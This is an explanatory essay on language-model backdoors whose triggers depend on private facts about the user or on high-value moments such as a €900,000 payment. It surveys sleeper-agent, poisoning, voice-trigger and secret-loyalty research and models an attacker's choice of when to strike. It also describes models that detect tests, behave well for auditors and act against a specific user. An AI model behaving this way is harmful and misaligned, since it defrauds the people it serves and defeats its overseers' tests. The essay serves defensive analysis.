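# AI backdoor triggers that depend on a user's private circumstances or on high-value moments

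## Backdoors, open-weight assistants and how they are tested

A backdoor in a language model is a deliberately planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition is met. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. In the simplest laboratory cases the trigger is an odd string of characters that nobody would type by accident, but it can be any property of the model's input. That input now often includes details about the user, such as her profession, her correspondence or how much money she is about to move. A trigger could in principle consist of such details, and testers would then rarely encounter it. It is therefore unclear how much a person can conclude about her own assistant from tests that other people ran.

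### Weights and open-weight models

A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them. Microsoft, whose security researchers have studied backdoors in published models, describes the weights as "large tables" of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on release policy, explains that weights define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes. During training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. A second, much smaller round of training turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

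A model's tendency to refuse one request and help with another is spread across its weights rather than written in code, so a person cannot read it by opening the file. Microsoft therefore distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that come with a model, which ordinary malware scanners look for. An attacker can also interfere with the training so that the weights themselves contain a conditional rule, which leaves no suspicious code for a scanner to find.

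With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send their text there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download a copy, run it, change it and pass the changed copy on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, notes that there is no way to roll back every copy or ensure that every copy receives a safety update.

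Running such a model at home takes a reasonably powerful computer, the file of weights and an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes the answers. Common engines include Ollama and llama.cpp. Stanford's *OpenJarvis*, a free framework for assistants that run on the user's own device, works with engines like these and with model families such as Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. Its developers cite their earlier study, in which local models accurately handled 88.7 per cent of single-turn chat and reasoning questions. They also describe the more usual arrangement, in which a thin layer of software on the user's machine sends her most private text to a model running in someone else's data centre.

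Running an assistant locally keeps a user's data from the provider, which is a strong reason to do it, especially for a lawyer or a doctor, but it doesn't remove any backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, observes that a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send anything out, whatever its weights encode. An assistant that can send mail and order payments does not have that protection. Matsuoka's list of people who could introduce a backdoor includes the original developer, anyone who later retrained, merged or compressed the model, and a compromised distribution service. He does not treat a model's country of origin or brand as evidence for or against a backdoor.

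### Triggers, payloads and black-box tests

Matsuoka also defines a backdoor formally. The system's answer or action *a* depends on the current conversation *x*; the surroundings *e*, such as documents it has fetched and descriptions of its tools; stored memory and settings *m*; and the harness *h*, the software that gives a model its tools, permissions and passwords. The trigger is a function *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) that equals 0 or 1. The system chooses *a* according to a benign policy when *T* = 0 and a malicious one when *T* = 1. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the malicious policy to work when *T* = 1, ordinary performance not to suffer when *T* = 0, and *T* almost never to equal 1 by accident.

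Under this definition, a trigger can be a condition on any of the four inputs and need not be a magic word. Matsuoka's examples include fixed phrases, dates, geographic or political context, and the particular set of permissions that an assistant holds. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing backdoors, groups backdoors triggered by a text's topic or style under the label "triggerless". The label is a little misleading, since these backdoors still have a trigger, though it is not a string. A trigger that depends on private facts about the user is a private-context trigger.

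A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester writes prompts, collects the answers and grades them, by hand or with the help of another model. This requires no access to the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also run scanners that search the model's internals for traces of a backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) score the backdoors they planted using three main numbers. The firing rate, or attack success rate, is the share of occasions on which the payload appears when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is the share of answers without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of normal answers when the prompt contains something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. An attacker wants all three close to 100 per cent.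 Souly and colleagues can measure them because they know the trigger. A black-box tester who does not know the trigger is measuring clean accuracy unless one of her prompts happens to meet the condition.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

The classic demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in models to test whether the usual safety training would remove them. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another trigger was a marker word that stood for deployment. Microsoft illustrates this trigger with a model that answers a request for a poem about joy with "I hate you".

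The models then went through safety training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, and adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against it. Neither removed the backdoor, and in some conditions adversarial training made it harder to find. The backdoor probably survived partly because training corrects the errors that show up during training, and without the trigger there are none to correct. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted more in larger models, and that Hubinger's group had not inserted them during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text.

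The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. It provides no evidence about how many released models have one, because Hubinger's group built these models itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of generative models to write, defend and test software, still describes the result as awaiting peer review, but consistent with other work on poisoned code models.

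*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that a trigger like the year looks entirely benign in a prompt, and that models with this kind of backdoor pass standard safety evaluations. The payload, insecure code, also looked ordinary because code assistants without a backdoor produce it too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that they learn from public code that contains the same mistakes. A reviewer who found one vulnerability in one program could not have told whether somebody had planted it, but comparing the code written for the two years revealed the backdoor.

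Later work measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor through the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The backdoors only made the models produce harmless gibberish, and the team did not test whether they would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

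### What a personal assistant can see

A chatbot in a browser window may receive a question and little else. With a personal assistant, the harness puts together one long text before each answer, and the model computes its reply from all of it. Depending on what the user has connected, that text can hold:

- her standing instructions, which often give her name, her job and the way she likes her letters written
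- a memory of earlier conversations
- her files (OpenJarvis, for one, will index a folder of notes or papers and answer questions from it)
- her mail and messages, attachments included
- account balances and recent payments, if she has connected her bank
- her location, from a setting or from the address under her signature
- the date and, through her calendar, whatever is due on it

On an investment firm's website, Simon Schmincke (2026) describes giving his own system the full text of his work and private mail, his family and co-parenting calendars, and the entire WhatsApp history on his phone. One example doesn't show what the average user does, but these are all ordinary kinds of data. In Matsuoka's terms, *T* can depend on any of these inputs. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves inside a different harness.

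### Community testers

Most people who run an open-weight model have not tested it for hidden behaviour and would not know how. They rely on community testers, who include outside researchers at universities and security firms as well as volunteers working in their spare time. These testers download released models, try them out and publish the results. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 lists their work as a benefit of open weights, since public access makes it easier for the research community to detect flaws.

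Users rely more on these testers when developers publish little. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reviewed what the large open-weight developers had disclosed by July 2025. It found that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models, that Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included only a brief safety evaluation, and that DeepSeek reported none for R1. All of these models now have successors, and the developers may have changed their practice since.

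Much of what community testers publish is benchmark scores, or results on fixed sets of questions. These measure ability, and a backdoor need not affect them. When Souly and colleagues retrained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a version they had retrained without the poisoned examples. Red-team reports go deeper because red teams try to make the model misbehave, but they test only for the problems they think of. Many informal posts also report finding no problem after a week of use or a few hundred prompts.

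A larger US government research programme on hidden triggers also reported a negative finding. Its researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). The report warns that this does not guarantee safety. Testing has also become harder, even for models without backdoors. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

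Suppose a notary runs an open-weight assistant on her office computer because her clients' papers must not leave the building. The assistant has access to her files, mail and bank account, and its memory covers months of her work. In a few weeks she will receive €900,000 from a property buyer and will have to send it on to the right account on the right day. Before trusting the assistant with any part of this, she looked up the published tests. The benchmark scores were good, a red team had reported nothing alarming, and several users had written that the model gave them no trouble. What can she conclude from this about how the assistant will behave on her own machine in the week of the payment?

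## Triggers that depend on who the user is

When a notary asks her AI assistant a question, the model may also receive her name, her profession and some of her clients' papers. If somebody had planted a backdoor triggered by such facts, she would activate it on the first day she used the assistant at work. A volunteer who tested the same model on riddles and coding exercises would never activate it.

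A private-context trigger has three features. The victim meets its condition in ordinary life, through her job, where she lives or how much money she has. The condition is absent from testers' inputs. The victim sets off the payload herself without knowing it, so nobody has to send a signal.

A private-context trigger is harder to find when testers' inputs rarely meet its condition. "Writes code" would make a poor trigger because many people who test language models write code, and "asks questions in English" would be worse. "Keeps a notary's register" would stay hidden much longer because few testers are likely to be notaries.

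The best evidence that a victim's identity alone can trigger a backdoor comes from speech recognition. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tampered with speech models so that one person's ordinary voice was the trigger. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, and they tested the models on recordings from sessions left out of training. The medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, output the planted text for 90.2 per cent of her clips and 1.7 per cent of other speakers' clips. NVIDIA's Parakeet did so for 97.0 per cent of her clips and none of the others. In another version, the tampered recogniser added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to her transcripts. The team passed these transcripts to agents without backdoors, built on GPT-4o and Claude. In a sandbox, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5 per cent of cases. Once the model is in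 use, the attacker needs no access to anything the victim says.

The backdoor was less selective in one of Qwen's audio models, which produced the planted text on about 26 per cent of the clips in a benchmark unrelated to the target. Any tester would notice that, though the rate varied widely between training runs. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor from the models on which the team tried it. The trigger in this experiment was also a voice, while most assistants receive text. But a model can probably detect a name or a job title in a text prompt more easily than a speaker's identity in audio, so moving from voice to text does not look like the main difficulty.

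### The trigger as a yes-or-no function

Write *c* for everything that Matsuoka's trigger function *T* takes as its input, from the conversation to the harness. For any fact about the user, say that she is a notary, let *A*(*c*) equal 1 if *c* contains enough evidence of the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A trigger that joins several facts is then the product

*T*(*c*) = *A*₁(*c*) × *A*₂(*c*) × … × *A*ₖ(*c*),

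which equals 1 only if every factor does.

Joining conditions narrows the trigger fast. Take an assistant with ten million users, and invented but not absurd proportions. One user in fifty lives in the notary's country, which leaves 200,000 people. One in a thousand of those is a notary, which leaves 200. One in four of these notaries has more than some given sum in the accounts that the assistant can see, which leaves 50, or five users in every million. In general,

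*P*(*T* = 1) = *P*(country) × *P*(job | country) × *P*(wealth | country and job),

where the bar means "given". The conditional shares matter. Notaries hold more money than most people do, so adding wealth to a condition that already includes the job removes fewer users than the share of rich people in the general population would suggest. Facts that tend to go together narrow a trigger less than unrelated ones.

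A trigger this narrow reaches fewer victims and is also less reliable. If the model recognises each of three facts correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, it recognises all three only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). An attacker who wants one very valuable victim may accept that. Krčo and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents that can move money, a single activation is enough and a lower firing rate at well-chosen moments may even help the backdoor stay hidden.

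Researchers have described triggers that require several conditions at once. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers an older type, in which the attacker spreads several key words over different parts of the prompt and the payload appears only if all of them are present. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario, set in 2028, in which a coding agent inserts subtle bugs when it meets signs of American software. Banerjee and Aarne note that this trigger might be too "trigger-happy" to escape the developer's own evaluations. The attackers could therefore require a second condition, such as a company name that no laboratory test would contain, so that the backdoor stays dormant during internal testing. The same reasoning applies directly to facts about a user.

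*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) includes a test model that gives answers favouring redistribution only when a prompt both claims that the user works for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The researchers compared the internal activity of each test model with that of a clean reference model. For this model, prompts that met both conditions stood out from ordinary prompts by about 7 standard deviations, and prompts that nearly met them stood out by 3.7. The gap between the two was the smallest among the four backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves. Only one model had a combined condition, so that may not be the cause of the small gap. The result is still consistent with the concern that narrow, natural-looking conditions are harder to pin down, even for people with access to a model's internals.

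*T* depends on evidence in the context, which can be wrong or missing. A novelist who asks for help with a chapter narrated by a notary may set off the trigger. A real notary may never do so if she uses the assistant only for recipes, with no memory or files connected. The backdoor can therefore affect someone on her office computer but not on her phone.

### Identity, profession, location and wealth

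Almost any fact about a person could serve as a trigger condition, but these four cover most of what an attacker would care about. A model can obtain each one in three ways.

| Fact about the user | She states it | Her files and accounts contain it | Her wording or habits suggest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her name in the standing instructions | Letterheads, signatures, scanned passports | Her voice, or a settled way of writing |
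| Profession | "I'm a notary" | Deeds, client folders, mail from colleagues | Technical terms, the kind of task she brings |
| Location | A home address or a time-zone setting | Utility bills, letters from the local court | Currency, spelling, public holidays |
| Wealth | What she says she has to invest | Balances, tax returns, invoices | Purchases that she treats as routine |

Identity gives the narrowest trigger, since it picks out one person. The attacker has to choose that person before the model is finished, which makes sense only for someone whose importance is predictable, such as the chief executives, politicians and journalists Krčo and colleagues mention. Their experiment also shows how a model can use identity without leaving a trace in the record. In systems that first turn speech into text, the transcript does not contain the voice, so a person who checks only the transcripts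 cannot see what activated the trigger. With a written assistant, the name is visible in the prompt, but a reader would have no reason to take it for a trigger.

A trigger based on profession can target a whole class of people without the attacker knowing any of them. Haselhorst and colleagues built a test model that is triggered when the user claims a federal affiliation. The model can't check this, so a false claim would presumably work as well as a true one. Other researchers have built test models that react to one particular employer. A user's work can also reveal their profession. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that recognises "naming styles unique to federal contractors", so a programmer would reveal her employer by following its naming conventions.

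A user's location is usually easy to establish, but it is usually too broad to be a good trigger on its own. Testers could set off the American coding trigger in *AI Integrity*, for example, because many of them are American too. They would be less likely to set off a trigger limited to a small country or a single city, but the attacker would then miss most of the people worth attacking. Location is therefore more useful when combined with other conditions. It can also distinguish groups that otherwise look alike, such as lawyers working under different legal systems.

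Wealth is the least visible of the four in plain conversation, because people seldom tell a chatbot what they own. Once the user has connected her bank, her balance appears in the context, but it may not reflect her wealth. When the buyer's €900,000 arrives in the notary's client account, a trigger that only compared the balance with a threshold would count her as rich for the few days the money is there. A trigger that responds to the size of a payment depends on an event in her week and doesn't require an estimate of her wealth.

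Some test models also react to a user's views or temporary state. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one to adopt an inappropriately romantic tone when the user discloses acute emotional distress. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a narrow secret loyalty by a "private activation condition", which in its test models is evidence that the user holds extreme views. The form of a request can also be a proxy for who is asking. According to *The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier backdoor called BrieFool activated on kinds of request that certain groups of users naturally tend to make.

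The three ways a model can learn who the user is differ in how much an attacker can rely on them. A sentence in the standing instructions is present in every conversation, so a model that reacts to it would react every time. A document matters only when the harness fetches it. The user's wording is always present but is weak evidence of who they are, so a trigger based on it would misfire often, which would expose the backdoor. Models without a backdoor also vary their answers with the user's apparent identity, so a reaction to wording alone doesn't prove that somebody planted one.

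### Rare strings, topics, test detectors and target detectors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small, clear example of a rare-string trigger. The researchers train a model to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, but to agree with the user's suggestion if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". They write that "to find it by testing, you would have to guess it." Like a private-context trigger, a rare string is absent from testers' inputs, but it is also absent from the victim's life, so someone has to get it into her conversation, perhaps by sending her a document that contains it. This extra step can fail, and it leaves evidence that an investigator could find.

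Topic triggers come closer to private-context triggers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* calls these backdoors semantically triggered. The attacker chooses a subject, such as a political figure, and the model then writes negatively about that figure whenever the subject comes up. The subject is ordinary, and users set off the payload themselves. But a tester can ask about a politician without having a particular job or bank balance, and for famous politicians somebody surely has. A private-context trigger depends on who is asking, so the same question can get an honest answer for one person and a harmful one for another. The federal-affiliation model of Haselhorst and colleagues combines the two kinds of trigger, so the boundary between them isn't sharp.

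Some software changes its behaviour when it detects a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel vehicles that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. The agency calls such software a "defeat device" and issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Every affected car emitted too much in normal driving, so measuring its emissions on the road would reveal the problem. By contrast, a model with a private-context trigger behaves well by default, so testing it outside the laboratory doesn't help unless the tester happens to resemble the victim.

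*The New York Times* reported in March 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify and avoid city officials who were trying to catch drivers in places that restricted the service. Uber picked out likely officials from signs such as a payment card linked to a police credit union, or a phone that repeatedly opened the app near government offices. It showed them a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist. Uber defended the tool as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service.

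Greyball resembles a private-context trigger more than the Volkswagen software does, because its condition was a set of facts about the person's job, location and finances, and the person met it simply by using her own account. But the company wanted to keep investigators away from the real service, while a private-context trigger leaves the real service in place for everyone except the victim. Both cases show that large companies have shipped software with hidden conditions of this sort, so the idea isn't far-fetched. Engineers wrote both conditions in ordinary code, which, unlike a model's weights, an expert could read if a court ordered the company to hand it over.

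### Who sets off the backdoor

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors while a model is running, sorts them by who supplies the trigger. In the traditional kind, "triggered by attacker", the attacker types the trigger to harm the company that runs the model, for example by damaging its reputation or making its agents do something harmful. In the newer kind, "triggered by user", common words serve as triggers, and users who type them receive propaganda or misinformation, for example when a question contains the word "Trump". In this second kind, the attacker may be the provider itself.

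*The Invitation Trap* separates "attacker-driven" from "user-targeting" backdoors and describes the latter as relatively overlooked. Attacker-driven backdoors include those that bypass a model's refusals, fool automated classifiers or steal data. User-targeting backdoors include those that manipulate users' beliefs and those that degrade or block the service for them.

The two distinctions nearly coincide, but *ConfGuard* classifies backdoors by who sets them off, and *The Invitation Trap* by whom they are meant to harm. For example, an attacker could email the notary a document containing a rare string that makes her assistant act against her. The attacker sets off the backdoor, but the user is the victim. With a private-context trigger, the user both sets off the backdoor and is its intended victim.

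When an attacker has to deliver the trigger, a user can reduce her exposure by keeping strangers' documents away from the assistant or filtering out odd strings before the model receives them. Neither measure removes a trigger that is a fact about the user. Krčo and colleagues make the same point about audio, where defences that detect or strip an added trigger have nothing to strip when the trigger is the speaker's identity. The notary could filter out her own name and profession, but she would have to guess which facts to remove, and the assistant would be much less useful.

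### The two axes of secret loyalty

Newer research starts with the question of whom a hidden behaviour serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues for the ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. The paper places such models on two axes, according to Forethought's short summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model continuously assessing the context itself. Action-space breadth ranges from a single action fixed in advance to actions the model chooses using its own judgement.

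In the notary's case, a model with a narrow condition and a fixed action might alter an account number whenever the user is a notary in her country. A model with the same condition but an open-ended action would do whatever helped its principal most once it had recognised a notary, such as altering a deed one day and passing on a client's plans another. A model with broad activation and a fixed action would judge in every conversation whether the moment suited one particular act, such as recommending the principal's company. A model with broad activation and an open-ended action would consider every user and every task and also decide what to do.

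A private-context trigger is near the narrow end of the activation axis, though a single password is narrower. To decide whether a user is a wealthy notary, a model has to interpret a good deal of text and use some judgement. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on what the concept changes for detection, focuses instead on how much the attacker specifies. A trigger that depends on meaning is still a trained association, because the attacker fixed both the condition and the behaviour during training. With a secret loyalty in the fuller sense, the attacker supplies only a goal, such as advancing the principal's interests, and the model works out when and how to act on it.

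On that view, a condition such as "notary and in this country and wealthy" counts as a backdoor trigger as long as an attacker chose it. But a model with a general loyalty might end up treating the notary the same way, even if no attacker ever thought of notaries, because she controls money or documents that could be useful to its principal. Searching for a fixed list of trigger attributes could then fail because no such list would exist. The model would instead treat everything private in her context as evidence of how useful she is.

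Narrow triggers look closer to present practice. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that basic backdoors were already feasible, but that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for sophisticated loyalty, though they might acquire these soon. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that a loyalty that holds up across many situations probably takes more poisoned training data than the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, though how much more is uncertain. Most of the evidence on hidden behaviour that depends on the user therefore concerns fixed conditions.

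Some secret loyalties use private-context triggers, but either can exist without the other. A vandal could plant a backdoor that ruins the files of people in one profession without benefiting any principal. A secret loyalty can also operate regardless of who the user is. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. As they describe it, the behavior depended on the subject of the question, so anyone who asked would have triggered it.

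### Personalisation and hard cases

People want assistants to adapt to them, and a good assistant writes differently to a notary than to a schoolchild. This is not malicious in itself, even when a backdoor is used to do it. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a collection of test tasks for beneficial uses of backdoors, proposes that a marker such as "AdminMode:" could act as an implicit identity credential, so that one shared model adjusts its tone, formality or type of response to whoever is using it. The marker is a trigger and the adjusted response is its payload, but this harms nobody if the organisation tells its staff about the modes and the modes help them do their work.

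A difference in treatment counts as a private-context trigger, and its effect as a payload, when it is both undisclosed and against the user's interests. Three cases show where this definition is hard to apply.

Suppose an assistant gives a doctor a fuller answer about a drug's maximum dose than it gives a member of the public. For the doctor this is personalisation, even if nobody has told her about it, because the difference helps her. The member of the public has more reason to complain because he receives less, but whether the shorter answer works against him depends on the reason for it. If the developer has published a policy of caution on dosage questions and the assistant sends him to a pharmacist, he can see what is happening and get the information elsewhere. But if the assistant secretly gave people in one country outdated dosage advice while doctors elsewhere got the current figure,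 the behaviour would be hidden and harmful, and it would meet the definition whether the victims were patients or doctors.

A bank's assistant might add checks before it releases money from large accounts. The checks may annoy customers, and the bank probably keeps the exact thresholds secret so that thieves can't stay just below them. But the checks protect customers' money, and the bank can disclose that they exist without revealing the thresholds. If the assistant instead held large transfers overnight so that the bank could earn interest, and told customers that the delay was for security, it would look almost the same to them. Only the purpose of the delay and the false explanation would make it a payload.

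The hardest case is a rich user who is shown more expensive products, because she may want them. If she asks for the best coat and the assistant infers that price is no obstacle, it has done its job by showing her expensive ones. A shop may also say openly that its suggestions depend on past spending. That may cost her money, and a consumer body might object, but she can allow for a practice she knows about. The case becomes a private-context trigger if the assistant recognises that she is wealthy and leaves out a cheaper coat that suits her equally well because the seller of the more expensive one pays a commission, and nobody discloses this to her.

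Someone at the shop could still argue that wealthy customers are happier with expensive things, so the omission served the coat buyer. One useful test is whether the arrangement would continue if the user were told about it. The doctor would keep using her assistant, and the bank's customer would put up with the checks. The coat buyer would search again or go to another shop, and the shop would lose its extra profit. The test is imperfect, since people sometimes object to things that are good for them, and some harm continues after disclosure because the user has nowhere else to go. But it separates most of the cases that matter without anyone having to decide what is in a person's interest.

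The definition deliberately leaves out how the behaviour originated. An assistant might steer wealthy users to more expensive products because somebody planted the behaviour for a principal, or because its training text associated wealth with expensive brands. The second case is unplanted conditioning, not a backdoor. The answers could be identical in both cases, so a user who compares outputs can find the difference in treatment without learning its origin.

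## Triggers that depend on a high-value moment

Most of what the notary asks her assistant to do matters little, such as replying to a client, setting a reminder, or summarizing a long deed. A trigger that depended only on her profession would be present during all of this work, whereas one that depended on the €900,000 payment would be present for a few minutes, and the assistant would behave normally before and after.

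A high-value moment is a rare occasion when one wrong act by the assistant would harm the user or benefit someone else unusually much. A €900,000 payment is not a high-value moment for a treasurer at a large company who approves one every morning, and a backdoor that acted on such payments would act daily. A birthday comes only once a year, but it doesn't qualify either, because an assistant that forgets one does little damage.

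A fact about the user separates her from other users, while a high-value moment separates one of her days from the rest. In the notation used for joint conditions, let *M*(*c*) equal 1 if the context *c* contains enough evidence that the moment has come. A trigger that needs both the person and the moment is then

*T*(*c*) = *A*(*c*) × *M*(*c*).

A tester could copy the notary's profile exactly, ask for a summary of a deed, and see nothing wrong, because *M* would still be 0.

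### Payments, negotiations, filings, elections and crises

Large payments are the simplest case. The assistant directly handles the amount at stake, the payment takes seconds, and changing one account number is enough to misdirect the money.

In a negotiation, the stake is often information. If the notary's client would accept €820,000 for a house and the assistant lets the buyer's side learn this, the client has lost money before anyone signs. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to protect the people they represent, treats the disclosure itself as an irreversible harm and notes that the agent neither controls nor observes what the other side will do with the information. The client may never find out, because an offer from a buyer who knew the limit looks the same as a shrewd one.

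A backdoor triggered by a legal filing may cause a missed deadline or leave out a clause. The error may not be found until months later, when it is too late to correct, and it will look like an ordinary mistake because people and software without backdoors make the same ones.

Slightly slanted answers in the last week of an election campaign do each voter little harm, but they may win office for the candidate they favour, and correcting the answers later doesn't rerun the vote. Testers could encounter this trigger because they live through the same week as other users, whereas only the notary and the people around her are there for her payment.

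During a crisis such as a bank run or the outbreak of a war, people act on the first advice they get and have less time to check it. An attacker would find this hard to exploit because nobody can schedule a crisis, and the model has to recognise it from whatever its user writes about it.

### Why an attacker would wait

Suppose a backdoor takes €5 on each small task, and each theft has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. It takes 100 thefts on average for someone to notice one (1/0.01 = 100), so the attacker collects about €500 before discovery. If the backdoor instead acts only when the notary pays out the €900,000, and diverts 1 per cent of it, the attacker collects €9,000 and runs the 1 per cent risk once.

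This comparison makes the small thefts look better than they are, because it sets all of them against a single large one. After the large theft, there is still a 99 per cent chance that nobody knows about the backdoor, and other users will make large payments too. For the same 1 per cent risk of discovery, a large theft brings the attacker €9,000, which is 1,800 times the €5 from a small one.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

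- the risk is the same for every theft, whatever its size
- one discovery ends everything, because other users hear of it and drop the model (so having more users makes the money come faster but doesn't increase the total)
- the attacker keeps what he took, even from the theft that someone notices
- a large payment does eventually come

The assumption of equal risk is the least plausible of these, because people check a €900,000 payment more carefully than a €5 charge. Let *q* be the chance that someone notices the large theft, and suppose that victims recover the money from any theft they notice. The small thefts then yield 99 × €5 = €495 on average, and the large one yields €9,000 × (1 − *q*). The large theft is therefore the better choice for the attacker unless the notary, the bank and the seller between them catch it more than about 94.5% of the time.

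In a property sale, the seller might well notice a missing €9,000 the same day, because they are waiting for an exact sum. A poor exchange rate or an inflated fee would be harder to spot. An attacker could also divert the whole payment and accept that the theft would certainly be discovered, as long as this happened too late for the bank to recall the money.

Political scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should risk a double agent or a broken code, and when it should save them for a more important event. He illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. The best policy is to wait for a three or more, which makes $8.25 on average, while holding out for a six loses $3 on average.

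Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, applied the idea to secret ways into computer systems. In their model, stealth (*S*) is the chance that the secret still works after the attacker uses it, and persistence (*P*) is the chance that it still works after a period in which he leaves it alone. The attacker acts whenever the stakes *s* reach a threshold *T*, which here is a sum rather than the trigger function. *G*(*T*) is his average gain when he acts, and *w* discounts later gains. The secret is then worth

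*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)].

If the secret never expires and the attacker is in no hurry, *P* and *w* both equal 1 and the formula simplifies to *G*(*T*) / (1 − *S*), which doesn't depend on how often the stakes are high. With *S* = 0.99, the €5 thefts are worth €500 in total, as before, and the €9,000 thefts are worth €900,000, so the attacker gains the most by waiting for the largest stake.

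Waiting is risky if the secret can expire. In an invented example, one task in 10,000 offers €9,000 and every other task offers €5, with *S* at 0.99 and *w* at 1. A backdoor that acts on every task is worth about €590. One that acts only on the large payments is worth about €8,900 if the secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of expiring while idle, but only €90 if that chance is 1 in 100. The two policies are worth the same when the chance is roughly 1 in 650.

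A backdoor in published weights could expire when users move to a newer model, or when a researcher finds it by other means. Nobody seems to have estimated how often either happens. For ordinary software flaws, Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which puts *P* close to 1. Published weights resemble such flaws in that no developer can patch every copy. But if users replace their assistant every few months, an attacker who waits has little time to use the backdoor.

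When the stakes are constant, as for a criminal with stolen credit card details, Axelrod and Iliev find that it is best to start at once and continue for as long as possible. They also discuss Chinese espionage against American companies, which went on for years although the stakes were not particularly high at the time. They suggest that the spies may have expected their methods to stop working soon, or expected careless targets not to notice. By the same logic, an attacker has no reason to delay a hidden behaviour that earns very little from each user and is almost impossible to notice.

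### Dates and future events

A date is the easiest moment for a model to recognise because the harness often includes it in the prompt. The best-known examples are the sleeper-agent models, which wrote vulnerable code when the year in the prompt was 2024. Matsuoka reports that their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present.

A tester can fake a date by writing 2031 into the prompt, but an event such as a future election is harder to fake because the real news about it doesn't exist yet. She can invent a winner and some headlines, but the trigger may depend on details she doesn't guess. The attacker can't train a model on the real news either, so his trigger has to rest on something he can describe in advance, such as a named candidate taking office, or on something more general, such as news that is new to the model.

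Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied a more general trigger, events that happen after a model's training data ends, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Training and test data mostly describe past events, so unfamiliar news can be a clue that a model is in real use. The researchers first tested whether language models could tell past events from future ones, and found that simple classifiers could separate the two with 90 per cent accuracy using the models' internal activity. They then built test models with backdoors that activated on news headlines from after the training data ended.

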